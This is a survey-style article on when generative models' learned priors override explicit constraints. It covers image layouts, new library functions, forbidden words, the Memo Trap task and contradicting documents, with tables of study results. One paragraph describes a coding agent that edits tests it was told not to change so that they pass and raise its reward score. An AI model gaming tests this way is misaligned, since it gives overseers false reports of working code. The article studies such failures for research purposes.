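# When learned priors override explicit constraints in generative models

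## What it means for a prior to override a constraint

Generative models produce text, program code or images after training on large collections of similar material. Training makes a model more likely to produce some outputs than others, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is" or four legs on a dog. This tendency, before the model takes any special requirement into account, is its prior. A constraint is an explicit requirement given at the time of use, such as a fact to rely on, a word to avoid, a function signature to follow or a box in which an object has to appear. The prior and the constraint usually favor the same output. When they conflict and the output follows the prior, the prior has overridden the constraint.

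Cho, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Benchmark and Iterative Inpainting for Layout-Guided Image Generation*, gave the image generator ReCo layouts, which are sets of labelled boxes showing where each object should appear. ReCo had learned from scenes with objects spread evenly over the canvas. When the boxes were in unusual places, such as along the edges, ReCo often painted objects outside their boxes and left out others.

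A second example comes from code. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, added the function `numpy.unique_values` in June 2024. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the documentation to GPT-4o mini, whose training data end in October 2023, and asked it to demonstrate the new function. The model wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`. It called the older function and used the new name only for the variable that stored the result, even when instructed to reason first and check its work afterwards.

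In the older text example, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, altered a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Their model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Current models rarely fail in such a simple setting. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single statement contradicting its learned knowledge 99.1% of the time.

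All three outputs look like what the model would have produced without the stated constraint. This suggests an override but doesn't establish one, since ReCo may be unable to draw well near the edge of a picture, and a model that answers "Germany" may be right to. In this report, an override is a violation in which the output moves toward what the prior favours, even though the user gave the constraint and the model could have met it. Each part of this definition takes some work to establish.

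### How the outputs come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling rule then picks a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The choice of rule affects how often violations appear. A forbidden token with a probability of 5% turns up in about one of every twenty random draws, but greedy decoding never picks it if another token is more probable.

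A constraint in the prompt is just more text. It shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, but no separate component checks the finished answer against the constraint. Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction on Internet text. A much shorter phase, instruction tuning, then trains the model to do what users ask.

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. To train one, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and have a network predict that noise, with the squared error as the penalty. Stable Diffusion, the public model that Cho and colleagues built on, does this on a compressed version of the image. Its network also receives the step number and a numerical encoding of the prompt. Conditioning means giving a generator extra input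 that its output should follow, such as a prompt or a layout. According to *TOGBench* (2026), some methods draw the layout's boxes as a map and pass it in through an add-on module, while others encode each box as a separate token.

Here too the constraint only influences a prediction. The network learns to use the boxes because they help it predict the noise, and nothing in the denoising procedure forces a box to contain its object. Some methods even switch the layout off partway. *Reason out Your Layout* (2023) injects the layout only during the early denoising steps, and objects did not always stay inside their boxes. The paper suggests that this happens because Stable Diffusion composes freely once the layout signal stops. A strong prior is often what makes the picture good, and the paper counts this freedom as an advantage because it lets the generator repair a bad layout.

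### Prior odds and leakage

Write x for the request without the constraint, c for the constraint and y for a possible output. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". We multiply the two factors for every possible output, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The first factor is the prior. The second can be read as a measure of fit, which is high for outputs that satisfy the constraint and low for outputs that break it. In the NumPy example, x is the request for a code sample, c is the documentation, and y ranges over all the programs the model might write.

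Suppose first that the constraint is hard. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) describes such a constraint as a set of valid outputs, with everything outside the set invalid. An invalid output then has a fit of zero, so multiplying its fit by any prior still gives zero. The prior cannot override the constraint, however strongly it favors invalid outputs, as long as it gives some probability to at least one valid output.

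A trained model offers no such guarantee. It applies the constraint softly, and some weight leaks through to outputs that should have none. Let a complying output have a fit of 1 and a violating output a fit of e, where e is a small number, the leakage. With one output of each kind the arithmetic is short:

odds of violation = prior odds of the violating output × e

If the prior favours the violating output by 99 to 1, that output would appear 99 times in 100 without the constraint. With a leakage of e = 0.05, the odds of violation are 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Reducing e to 0.001 lowers that probability to about 9%. With an even prior, a leakage of 0.05 produces violations only about 5% of the time. The table gives some values in between.

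| Leakage e | Violations at prior odds of 1 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

The leakage is the same across the top row, yet the model seems reliable at one end and very unreliable at the other. A test on requests with even prior odds would not reveal what happens at 99 to 1, where holding violations to 1% requires a leakage of about 0.0001. The description also predicts that doubling the prior odds with e fixed will double the odds of violation, which experiments can check.

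This reasoning adapts an argument from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) about why probability should matter in tasks that have exactly one right answer. One of the paper's tasks was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so fit alone should determine the answer. But a network is unlikely to estimate the fit perfectly, so several candidate sentences keep some weight, and the prior favors the more ordinary ones. The 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was ordinary and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that is far more common in written text.

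McCoy and colleagues analyse the problem that training poses, and expect a language model's behaviour to look as if the problem had been solved by multiplying a prior by a fit. They explicitly do not claim that models perform this computation, and none of this is an established account of what happens inside a model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the argument in the same way. The leakage e needs at least as much caution. It summarises how often violations get through, it may well differ from one item to the next, and anyone who adjusts it freely after the fact can fit any violation rate. McCoy and colleagues also left instruction tuning out of their analysis, although that phase of training should do the most to reduce e.

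### Other failures that look like override

A model may be unable to produce the required output at all. Both existing generators that Cho and colleagues tested scored zero on layouts of tiny objects, which is hard to attribute to a preference for something else. This inability can be hard to distinguish from override, because an output that a model cannot produce and one to which its prior gives almost no probability look the same from outside. The practical check is to request the same output in a way that doesn't conflict with the prior. The type of error can also help tell them apart. *OverLayBench* (2025) sorts layout failures into five types and separates objects that stray from their boxes from objects that are fused or deformed. Two overlapping objects fused into one are weak evidence that the prior pulled the model toward the usual arrangement.

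A model may also violate a constraint it has not understood. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) separates comprehension of a prohibition from compliance with it, arguing that if the instruction lowers the probability of a forbidden word, the model has registered the instruction even if it still produces the word. That seems right, though a lower probability shows only that the instruction had an effect in the right direction. The distinction can be harder to draw in code. In tests by Ashik and colleagues, 43.4% of the outputs that failed to adopt a modified function had the right function name but did not reflect the change to its parameters. Either a strong prior for the old parameters or a failure to pick the detail out of the documentation would produce that code.

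Justified distrust is the hardest case to separate from a prior overriding a constraint, because a model that departs from the supplied text may be right to do so. In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) trace conflicts between a model's knowledge and the supplied text to two main causes: outdated knowledge in the model and misinformation in the text. The text is more reliable only in the first case. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told small Llama models that functions or operators in the models' own code had become obsolete. The models complied least when the statement concerned a basic Python operator, which the researchers note Python is very unlikely ever to retire.

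Models also commonly make the opposite error of giving up a correct prior for a false text. *ClashEval* (2024) calls this context bias and distinguishes it from prior bias, where a model keeps its own wrong answer despite a correct text. GPT-4o kept a wrong answer against a correct text in 4% of cases and gave up a right answer for a false text in 61%. A supplied statement is therefore best treated as a constraint only when the task requires the model to follow it. A user who asks what the Taiwan passage says has stated a constraint, even though the passage is false.

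A model can also violate a constraint to gain a reward, rather than because of a learned prior. Developers often train models to raise a score, such as the number of software tests that their code passes. A coding agent told not to change the tests may edit them so that they pass. This edit violates an explicit constraint, but the agent makes it to raise the score, and it need not resemble what programmers usually write. Removing the reward should make such violations rarer, whereas an override by a prior should persist for as long as the forbidden output remains the usual one.

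### Three tests that point to override

The most direct test uses matched items, two versions of a task that are as similar as possible except that the usual output is correct in one and wrong in the other. The second version is called a counterfactual item. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models that answer questions about pictures, where the picture acts as the constraint. They changed one feature of familiar subjects, such as giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones.

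*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found a smaller gap of the same kind in text. Even when told to answer only from a given passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's beliefs than when the passage agreed with them.

A performance gap between matched items shows that models do worse on the altered item, but not whether that item is harder for some reason other than the conflict. Careless construction can make the cause harder to identify. *CounterCount* (2026) faults earlier picture tests for leading questions and inconsistent scenes, which mix several causes of error. Artificial conflicts may also exaggerate the problem. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models reject supplied text less often when the documents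 are realistic.

A model's mistakes can help show whether a prior has overridden a constraint. When a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog, its wrong answers should cluster on four if the prior overrides the constraint, but scatter over three, six and seven if the legs are merely hard to count. Answering four is a prior-consistent error, a wrong output that matches what the model would have produced without the constraint. In the study by Vo and colleagues, 75.70% of all answers to the altered pictures were the usual answer, which, given the overall accuracy, works out to roughly nine in ten errors. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for override because some questions allow only yes or no, so every error on them is automatically the usual answer. Counting questions are better evidence because they have many possible wrong answers.

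Clustering means little unless the experimenter knows the model's usual answer. Bae and colleagues find it by asking the model the question on its own. They record the reply, write a statement that contradicts it, and sort the new replies by whether they keep the old answer, follow the statement or do neither. An experimenter could do the same for images by generating the picture once without its boxes.

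In code, the pattern is more mixed than the NumPy example suggests. Ashik and colleagues examined 195 outputs that failed to adopt an update. Only 16.4% used just the function that the update was meant to replace, while many others called functions that do not exist. The 16.4% figure probably understates the share of prior-consistent errors, because the researchers classified the `np.unique` case as an omission.

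The remaining test varies the strength of the prior and measures the violation rate, which should rise with the prior under the odds formula. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. The experiment placed the model's own answer in the conversation, then presented a contradicting statement. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the statement for 84.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% of the most-viewed ones. All five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, adopted it less often for the more-viewed subjects. When the contradicting statement appeared without the model's earlier answer, four of the five showed almost no such trend.

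This is good evidence that the strength of the prior matters, at least once the model's own answer is under consideration. It is weaker evidence of override, because sensible distrust would produce the same curve. The better established a fact is, the more reason there is to doubt a single sentence that contradicts it. A cleaner test would use a constraint that makes no claim about the world, so that the model has nothing to disbelieve. An instruction to avoid a certain word is one such constraint, and Rana found that violations of it rose from 5% of answers to 44% as the forbidden word became more probable.

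## A measured case: forbidding the likeliest word

If a request asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris", almost any other word would satisfy the constraint. Rana gave 2,500 such requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. The model's weights are public, so Rana could read and change values inside it as well as count its mistakes.

Every prompt had one natural one-word answer. Some were idioms with a word missing, such as "Spill the ___". Others asked for facts or common knowledge, described a scene, or were deliberately surreal. A second language model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept the prompt only if the model's answer matched that word. The baseline version asked for exactly one English word. The constrained version added a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." Qwen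 gave 16 randomly sampled answers to each version of each prompt, for a total of 40,000 answers under the prohibition. An answer broke the prohibition if it contained the forbidden word as a whole word.

### Semantic pressure and the violation rate

Semantic pressure, written P0, is the probability that the model gives a certain word as its answer before anyone forbids it:

P0 = Σ P(v | x) · P(end | x, v)

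x is the baseline prompt, and the sum runs over every spelling v of the word (capitalised or not, with or without a leading space). The first factor is the probability that the model produces that spelling. The second is the probability that the word then ends, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". P0 is therefore the prior for one particular output.

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the 40,000 answers:

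probability of violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The curve gives σ(−2.95), about 5%, at P0 = 0; σ(−1.57), about 17%, at P0 = 0.5; and σ(−0.19), about 45%, at P0 = 1. The measured rates follow.

| Semantic pressure P0 | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% |
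| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% |

The curve fits the ends of the table well but the middle less well, where the measured rate barely changes between 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubles. The middle rows contain few prompts because Qwen rarely gave a word an intermediate probability.

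Pressure predicts average violation rates much better than it predicts the result for any one prompt. The curve accounts for 93% of the variation among the five averages, though fitting five averages is not a demanding test. On single answers, its pseudo-R², which measures improvement over predicting the same violation rate for every prompt, is only 0.165. Individual prompts scatter widely at every level of pressure, so a developer could use P0 to estimate how often a class of prohibitions will fail, but not to predict which ones.

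The odds formula, in which the odds of violation equal the prior odds times a leakage, correctly predicts that violations rise with P0 but overstates how much. With any fixed leakage, violations would vanish as P0 approaches 0 and become certain as it approaches 1, whereas the fitted rates there are 5% and 45%. Near P0 = 0.5 the prior odds are even, so a violation rate of 21% implies a leakage of about 0.27. In the top row P0 averages roughly 0.93, or odds of 13 to 1, so a rate of 44% implies a leakage of only about 0.06. The instruction may work better against strongly expected words, or the leakage may vary so much between prompts that no single value can describe the average. The second explanation is at least part of the answer, because the instruction has very different effects on prompts with the same pressure.

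### What differs when suppression fails

Rana sorted the prompts by whether Qwen's greedy answer under the prohibition contained the forbidden word, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Pressure averaged 0.80 in failures and 0.39 in successes, so a fair comparison has to hold it constant. Among prompts with P0 of 0.8 or more, the instruction reduced the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by 0.19 in failures.

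The forbidden word's average probability fell from about 0.93 to about 0.03 in successes and 0.74 in failures. Part of this gap follows from how the groups are defined, since a greedy answer contains the word only if it has stayed probable, but the definition doesn't require a gap this large. If the instruction had lowered the word's probability by a similar amount on every prompt, most prompts would have landed somewhere in between. Instead, it seems to have worked almost completely on about half of these prompts and rather little on the others.

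The logit lens shows where the two groups separate. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer reads the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, which gives the probability the word would have if processing stopped there.

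Up to layer 21, the lens reading for the forbidden word stays near zero in every group. Without the prohibition, it then rises together in high-pressure failures and successes, ending at 0.94 and 0.93. With the prohibition, it rises to 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls to 0.22. The lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words can share, and this probably explains why 0.22 is well above the 0.03 for the whole word. The near-zero early readings show only that the final conversion detects no trace of the word in those layers, which may still hold the information in another form.

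Rana then used direct logit attribution to divide the word's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, among the components that produced it. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the logit is a sum of their contributions if we treat the model's last rescaling step as fixed.

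The feed-forward networks in the late layers raise the forbidden word's logit in both failures and successes, with or without the prohibition. Attention in the last few layers lowers it. For high-pressure prompts under the prohibition, the feed-forward network of layer 27 adds 12.4 to the logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in the same layer subtracts 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. If a competing word's logit stayed the same, the feed-forward difference would make the forbidden word's odds against that word about 16 times higher in failures than in successes, and the attention difference would make them 1.5 times higher.

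Attention still matters, because a feed-forward network works on one position at a time. The instruction can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention, so whatever weakens the feed-forward push when the model obeys the instruction must have arrived that way earlier.

Activation patching tests cause more directly. Rana reran the constrained prompts from 125 failures and 125 successes, patching one layer at a time. Each run replaced the residual stream after that layer, at the position where the answer begins, with its value from the baseline run. If the word's probability changed, the replaced vector carried some of the instruction's effect.

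Swaps up to layer 17 changed almost nothing, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. In successful runs, even a swap after layer 25 raised the word's probability by no more than 0.07. The rise reached 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. The last two layers can therefore do most of the suppression even when their input at that position comes from a run without the prohibition. Replacing a single layer's attention output had much smaller effects, at most 0.10.

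In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had raised it. Rana takes this as a sign that the instruction had primed the word. But the patched prompts came equally from the five pressure ranges, whereas 70% of all failures lie in the top range, where the instruction lowered the word's probability on average. A swap after the last layer reproduces the baseline output, so its result depends on which prompts are in the sample. Patching is better evidence for where the instruction takes effect, from about layer 18 onward, than for how it affects a typical failure.

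### Does naming the word cause the violation?

According to the priming hypothesis, a popular explanation for these failures, forbidding a word makes the model more likely to produce it. The idea comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Similarly, a prompt that forbids "Paris" includes the word "Paris" in the model's input.

Forbidding a word sometimes makes it more likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Because successes are three times as numerous, that amounts to about 170 failures and 240 successes, so Qwen complied more often than not even when the instruction had made the word more likely. The effect is clearest in failures with a pressure below 0.2, where the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. The obvious candidate for the cause is the word's mention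 in the prompt. These cases, 62 of the 624 failures, are violations but not overrides, because the prior did not favour the word.

In 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to stop the model from using it. In another 33%, the instruction lowered the probability by less than that or left it unchanged.

The attention measurements don't support the priming hypothesis either. If mentioning the forbidden word acted as a cue, we might expect the model to attend to it more in failures. At the position where the answer begins, Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of Rana's paper didn't include this comparison with successes. A rule that accepts either sign of priming covers 94% of both failures and successes, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

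*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for priming. The study tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, by placing filler text of varying length after an instruction not to mention a word, then measuring the word's probability. The probability was highest soon after the instruction, especially when the filler was on the same topic, although GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none of this rebound. By disabling attention heads (the separate units that make up attention in a layer) one at a time, the study traced the rebound to a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers.

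Their main score compares the word's probability shortly after the prohibition with its probability after the longest filler, up to 1,024 tokens later. This is a weakness because a recently mentioned word may be more probable than one mentioned long ago, whether or not the prompt forbade it. The middle-layer location differs from Rana's late layers, but the studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

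Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the forbidden concept inside Llama-3.1-8B with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the model's internal values. The probes detected a forbidden concept more readily than an unmentioned one, but less readily than a requested one. A true white-bear effect would make the forbidden concept the easiest to detect. Some of the signal appeared within the first four layers, which supports the caution about the logit lens's flat early readings. However, the study excluded answers that mentioned the forbidden concept, so its results cover only successful suppression and cannot show what goes wrong when suppression fails.

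The direct test of priming would be to forbid the word without naming it, for instance by banning the names of cities. Rana suggests this test but did not run it. Until someone does, priming is a plausible explanation for the low-pressure failures but a weak one for the rest.

### How far the result reaches

All of Rana's figures come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how often larger or newer models violate such constraints. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports 97.4% compliance for GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning, using prompting alone, in a word-guessing game with forbidden words.

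The one-word format probably makes the task harder, because Qwen had to answer at once, with no room to reason or to phrase its way around the word. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) offers indirect evidence that such answers are fragile. In its experiment, 13 models received an instruction followed by up to 50 fabricated earlier replies that broke it. On average, the models' next replies followed the instruction 27% of the time when it required one fixed output and 43% when it required varied, longer replies such as translations. Turning on reasoning raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on the fixed outputs. The pressure to break the instruction came from the conversation rather than from training, so these percentages don't apply to Qwen's task, but the effect of answer length may.

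High pressure also often goes with a lack of good alternatives. "The capital of France is ___" has one correct one-word answer, so a model that avoids it has to say something wrong or evasive. A descriptive prompt with a P0 of 0.3 may have several acceptable answers. The violation rate could therefore rise with pressure partly because acceptable alternatives are harder to find, apart from any failure to suppress a habit. Testing prompts that have a strongly preferred answer and an equally correct synonym would separate these two causes.

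The figures in the paper's first version are unreliable because that version counted overlapping spellings twice in P0, omitted the chat formatting that Qwen expects, and let earlier patches contaminate later ones. All the numbers here come from the corrected version, for which Rana reran every experiment.

### The Memo Trap task

The same conflict had already appeared in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One of them, Memo Trap, asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending. A typical item asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it assigns "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so random guessing would score 50%.

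Human checkers agreed with the intended answers on every item they saw, but most families of models did steadily worse as they got larger. GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it both scored below chance, and GPT-4 also scored below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models having memorised more sayings and being more inclined to recite them. In terms of the odds formula, scale raised the prior odds of "fonder" faster than it reduced the leakage.

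The task is cruder than Rana's. It offers only two options, so we cannot tell from an error whether the model was reciting or merely confused. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a model that begins with the familiar word might still go on to end the sentence as instructed.

The decline eventually stopped. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the task on Google's PaLM models. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with and without written reasoning.

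| PaLM size (parameters) | Original prompt | One solved example | The same example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6% | 55.1% | 4.5% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| 62 billion | 31.0% | 69.7% | 90.4% |
| 540 billion | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |

With the original prompt, accuracy falls and then partly recovers as models get larger, but the largest model is still below chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models have learned to complete the quote but not yet to suppress that habit when told to. They call this speculative, and their experiments don't test it. Examples and reasoning raise accuracy much more than size does. In the last column, the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing between two options, so 50% is not the right baseline there, which helps explain the smallest model's 4.5%.

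Small models without instruction tuning still fail the task. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports scores of 24.5% to 26.6% on Memo Trap's proverbs for Gemma-2b, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B, the newest of the three, scored lowest.

Results are more mixed for models trained to reason before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved on Memo Trap as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when extended reasoning was turned on, and reasoning for longer made no further difference.

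Memorisation is still linked to error in related tasks. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) required models to work with altered values for well-known physical constants. Larger models did worse and were more often confidently wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on famous riddles and on altered versions with different answers. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model remembered the original, its odds of solving the original rose by 43% and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%.

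## Answers that contradict facts or conditions in the prompt

A document in a prompt can be factually wrong, unlike a ban on a word. If a user pastes in a report and asks a question about it, the report may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Researchers study such cases with conflict tests.

As in the experiments by Bae and colleagues, the experimenter asks a question first on its own and then with a text that contradicts the model's answer, and sorts the new replies by whether they follow the text, keep the remembered answer or do neither. Context reliance is the share of replies that follow the text. Longpre and colleagues used a measure of the opposite tendency:

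memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the text)

The ratio ignores replies that give neither the answer from memory nor the answer from the text. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 50%, but so does a model that gives each a tenth of the time and something else otherwise.

A model's reply may be a guess rather than a remembered answer. To filter out guesses, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models for an answer and a paragraph of supporting background, then showed each model its own paragraph and repeated the question. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. On factual questions, GPT-4 changed its answer 3.9% of the time, and Vicuna-33B, a small open model, did so 16.6% of the time.

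### Swapped names and rewritten passages

The passage about a declaration of war on Taiwan is an example of the older way to create a conflict. Longpre and colleagues took a passage containing the correct answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with another name, usually of the same type. They gave the altered passages to T5 models, Google language models that they had trained further on large sets of questions, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on search-engine questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

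Much of what these models memorised came from that further training. The search-question model had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in its training set. On familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Swapping names made the passages less fluent. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Longpre and colleagues also made some swaps deliberately absurd, for instance by putting a name where a date or number belonged. With these swaps, the model kept its old answer to familiar questions at least 83% of the time, and the researchers comment that there may have been good reason to doubt the passage.

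Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a coherent paragraph from scratch in support of a rival answer. A second model checked that the paragraph supported that answer. The models being tested then chose between their remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

They also tested swapped names on the same models. One swapped passage called London the capital of the USA and mentioned the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The models mostly kept their old answers when names were swapped, even though they were instructed to use the passage, but mostly gave them up when shown coherent false paragraphs. With two such paragraphs and no evidence for the original answer, the memorisation ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for ChatGPT.

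The contrast explains much of why early studies described models as stubborn and later ones described them as compliant. A swapped passage still contains clues to the original answer, so a model that says "Washington D.C." may be responding to the monument as well as to its training. Its answer is weak evidence of a prior overriding the context, because the context itself supports both answers. Differences between old and new models cannot explain the reversal, since Xie and colleagues got both results from the same models.

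The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In two of the model families that Xie and colleagues tested, larger models also kept their original answers more often when the names were swapped. Longpre and colleagues attribute the size effect in their own results to memorisation, while Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting incoherent passages. Swapping names cannot distinguish between these explanations.

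### Passages on both sides

Search engines rarely return a single document, so Xie and colleagues also mixed passages that supported the model's answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorisation ratio on factual questions.

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
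| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 kept its answer half the time when the evidence was two to one against it. With one passage on each side, it kept its answer more often for better-known subjects, reaching about 80% for the most popular. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That seems a little harsh, because balanced evidence should leave anyone with an opinion roughly where they started. The term also seems harsh for another of their results, because people too ask for more detail before they accept something surprising. When the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT adopted that answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%, whereas cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

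Sensitivity to the order of the passages is a clearer fault, because the order has no bearing on which answer is true. Llama2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points.

### One false sentence and five recent models

Those models are all old now. In 2026 Jeripity Venkata ran a conflict test on five newer ones, using 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each "document" was a single sentence naming the wrong person or thing, such as a claim that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis. The whole study took 9,970 calls to the models.

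Some prompts contained only the false sentence and the question. Others first restated the model's earlier answer, or included it in the conversation as the model's own reply, before giving the false sentence. In a smaller experiment on 100 questions, the prompts specified which source to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | With a reminder of its answer | After its own reply | Told to use its own knowledge |
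|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. This is the only version of the test that imposes a constraint in the strict sense, and the models' learned knowledge almost never overrode it. The models more often failed by relying on the document when they should not have. DeepSeek V3 usually repeated the false sentence even when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model not to use it.

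Jeripity Venkata explains the pattern with three situations. If a text stands alone, its quality should matter most. If it competes with the model's own answer, the outcome depends on how familiar the fact is to the model. If the task names the source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else. The experiments support the claims about familiarity and instructions, but the claim about quality rests on earlier studies, because every document here was the same kind of plain assertion. These assertions were still effective, which suggests that recent models can abandon an answer without reading an elaborate passage, as long as nothing else in the prompt supports that answer.

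The drop after the model's own reply is real, but its cause is hard to identify. Jeripity Venkata argues that the commercial models treat a reminder as more user input, whereas their own reply creates a true conflict. However, the wording also changed. Only the conversational version included a statement that a new source disagreed, which might lead a model to weigh the two answers against each other.

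Many of the remembered answers were also wrong. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 39.6%, so some of the conflicts were between a false sentence and a wrong answer. Wrong answers don't explain the high rates in the first column, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still adopted the lone sentence 98.7% of the time for the most popular third of subjects. They may matter more for Llama 4 Maverick. After a reminder of its answer, it adopted the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

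### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the conflict fixed and varied the task the model had to perform. They took questions with two defensible answers from earlier collections of conflicting sources. To find out which answer a model believed, they asked it about each answer separately, in several phrasings, and kept the question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other.

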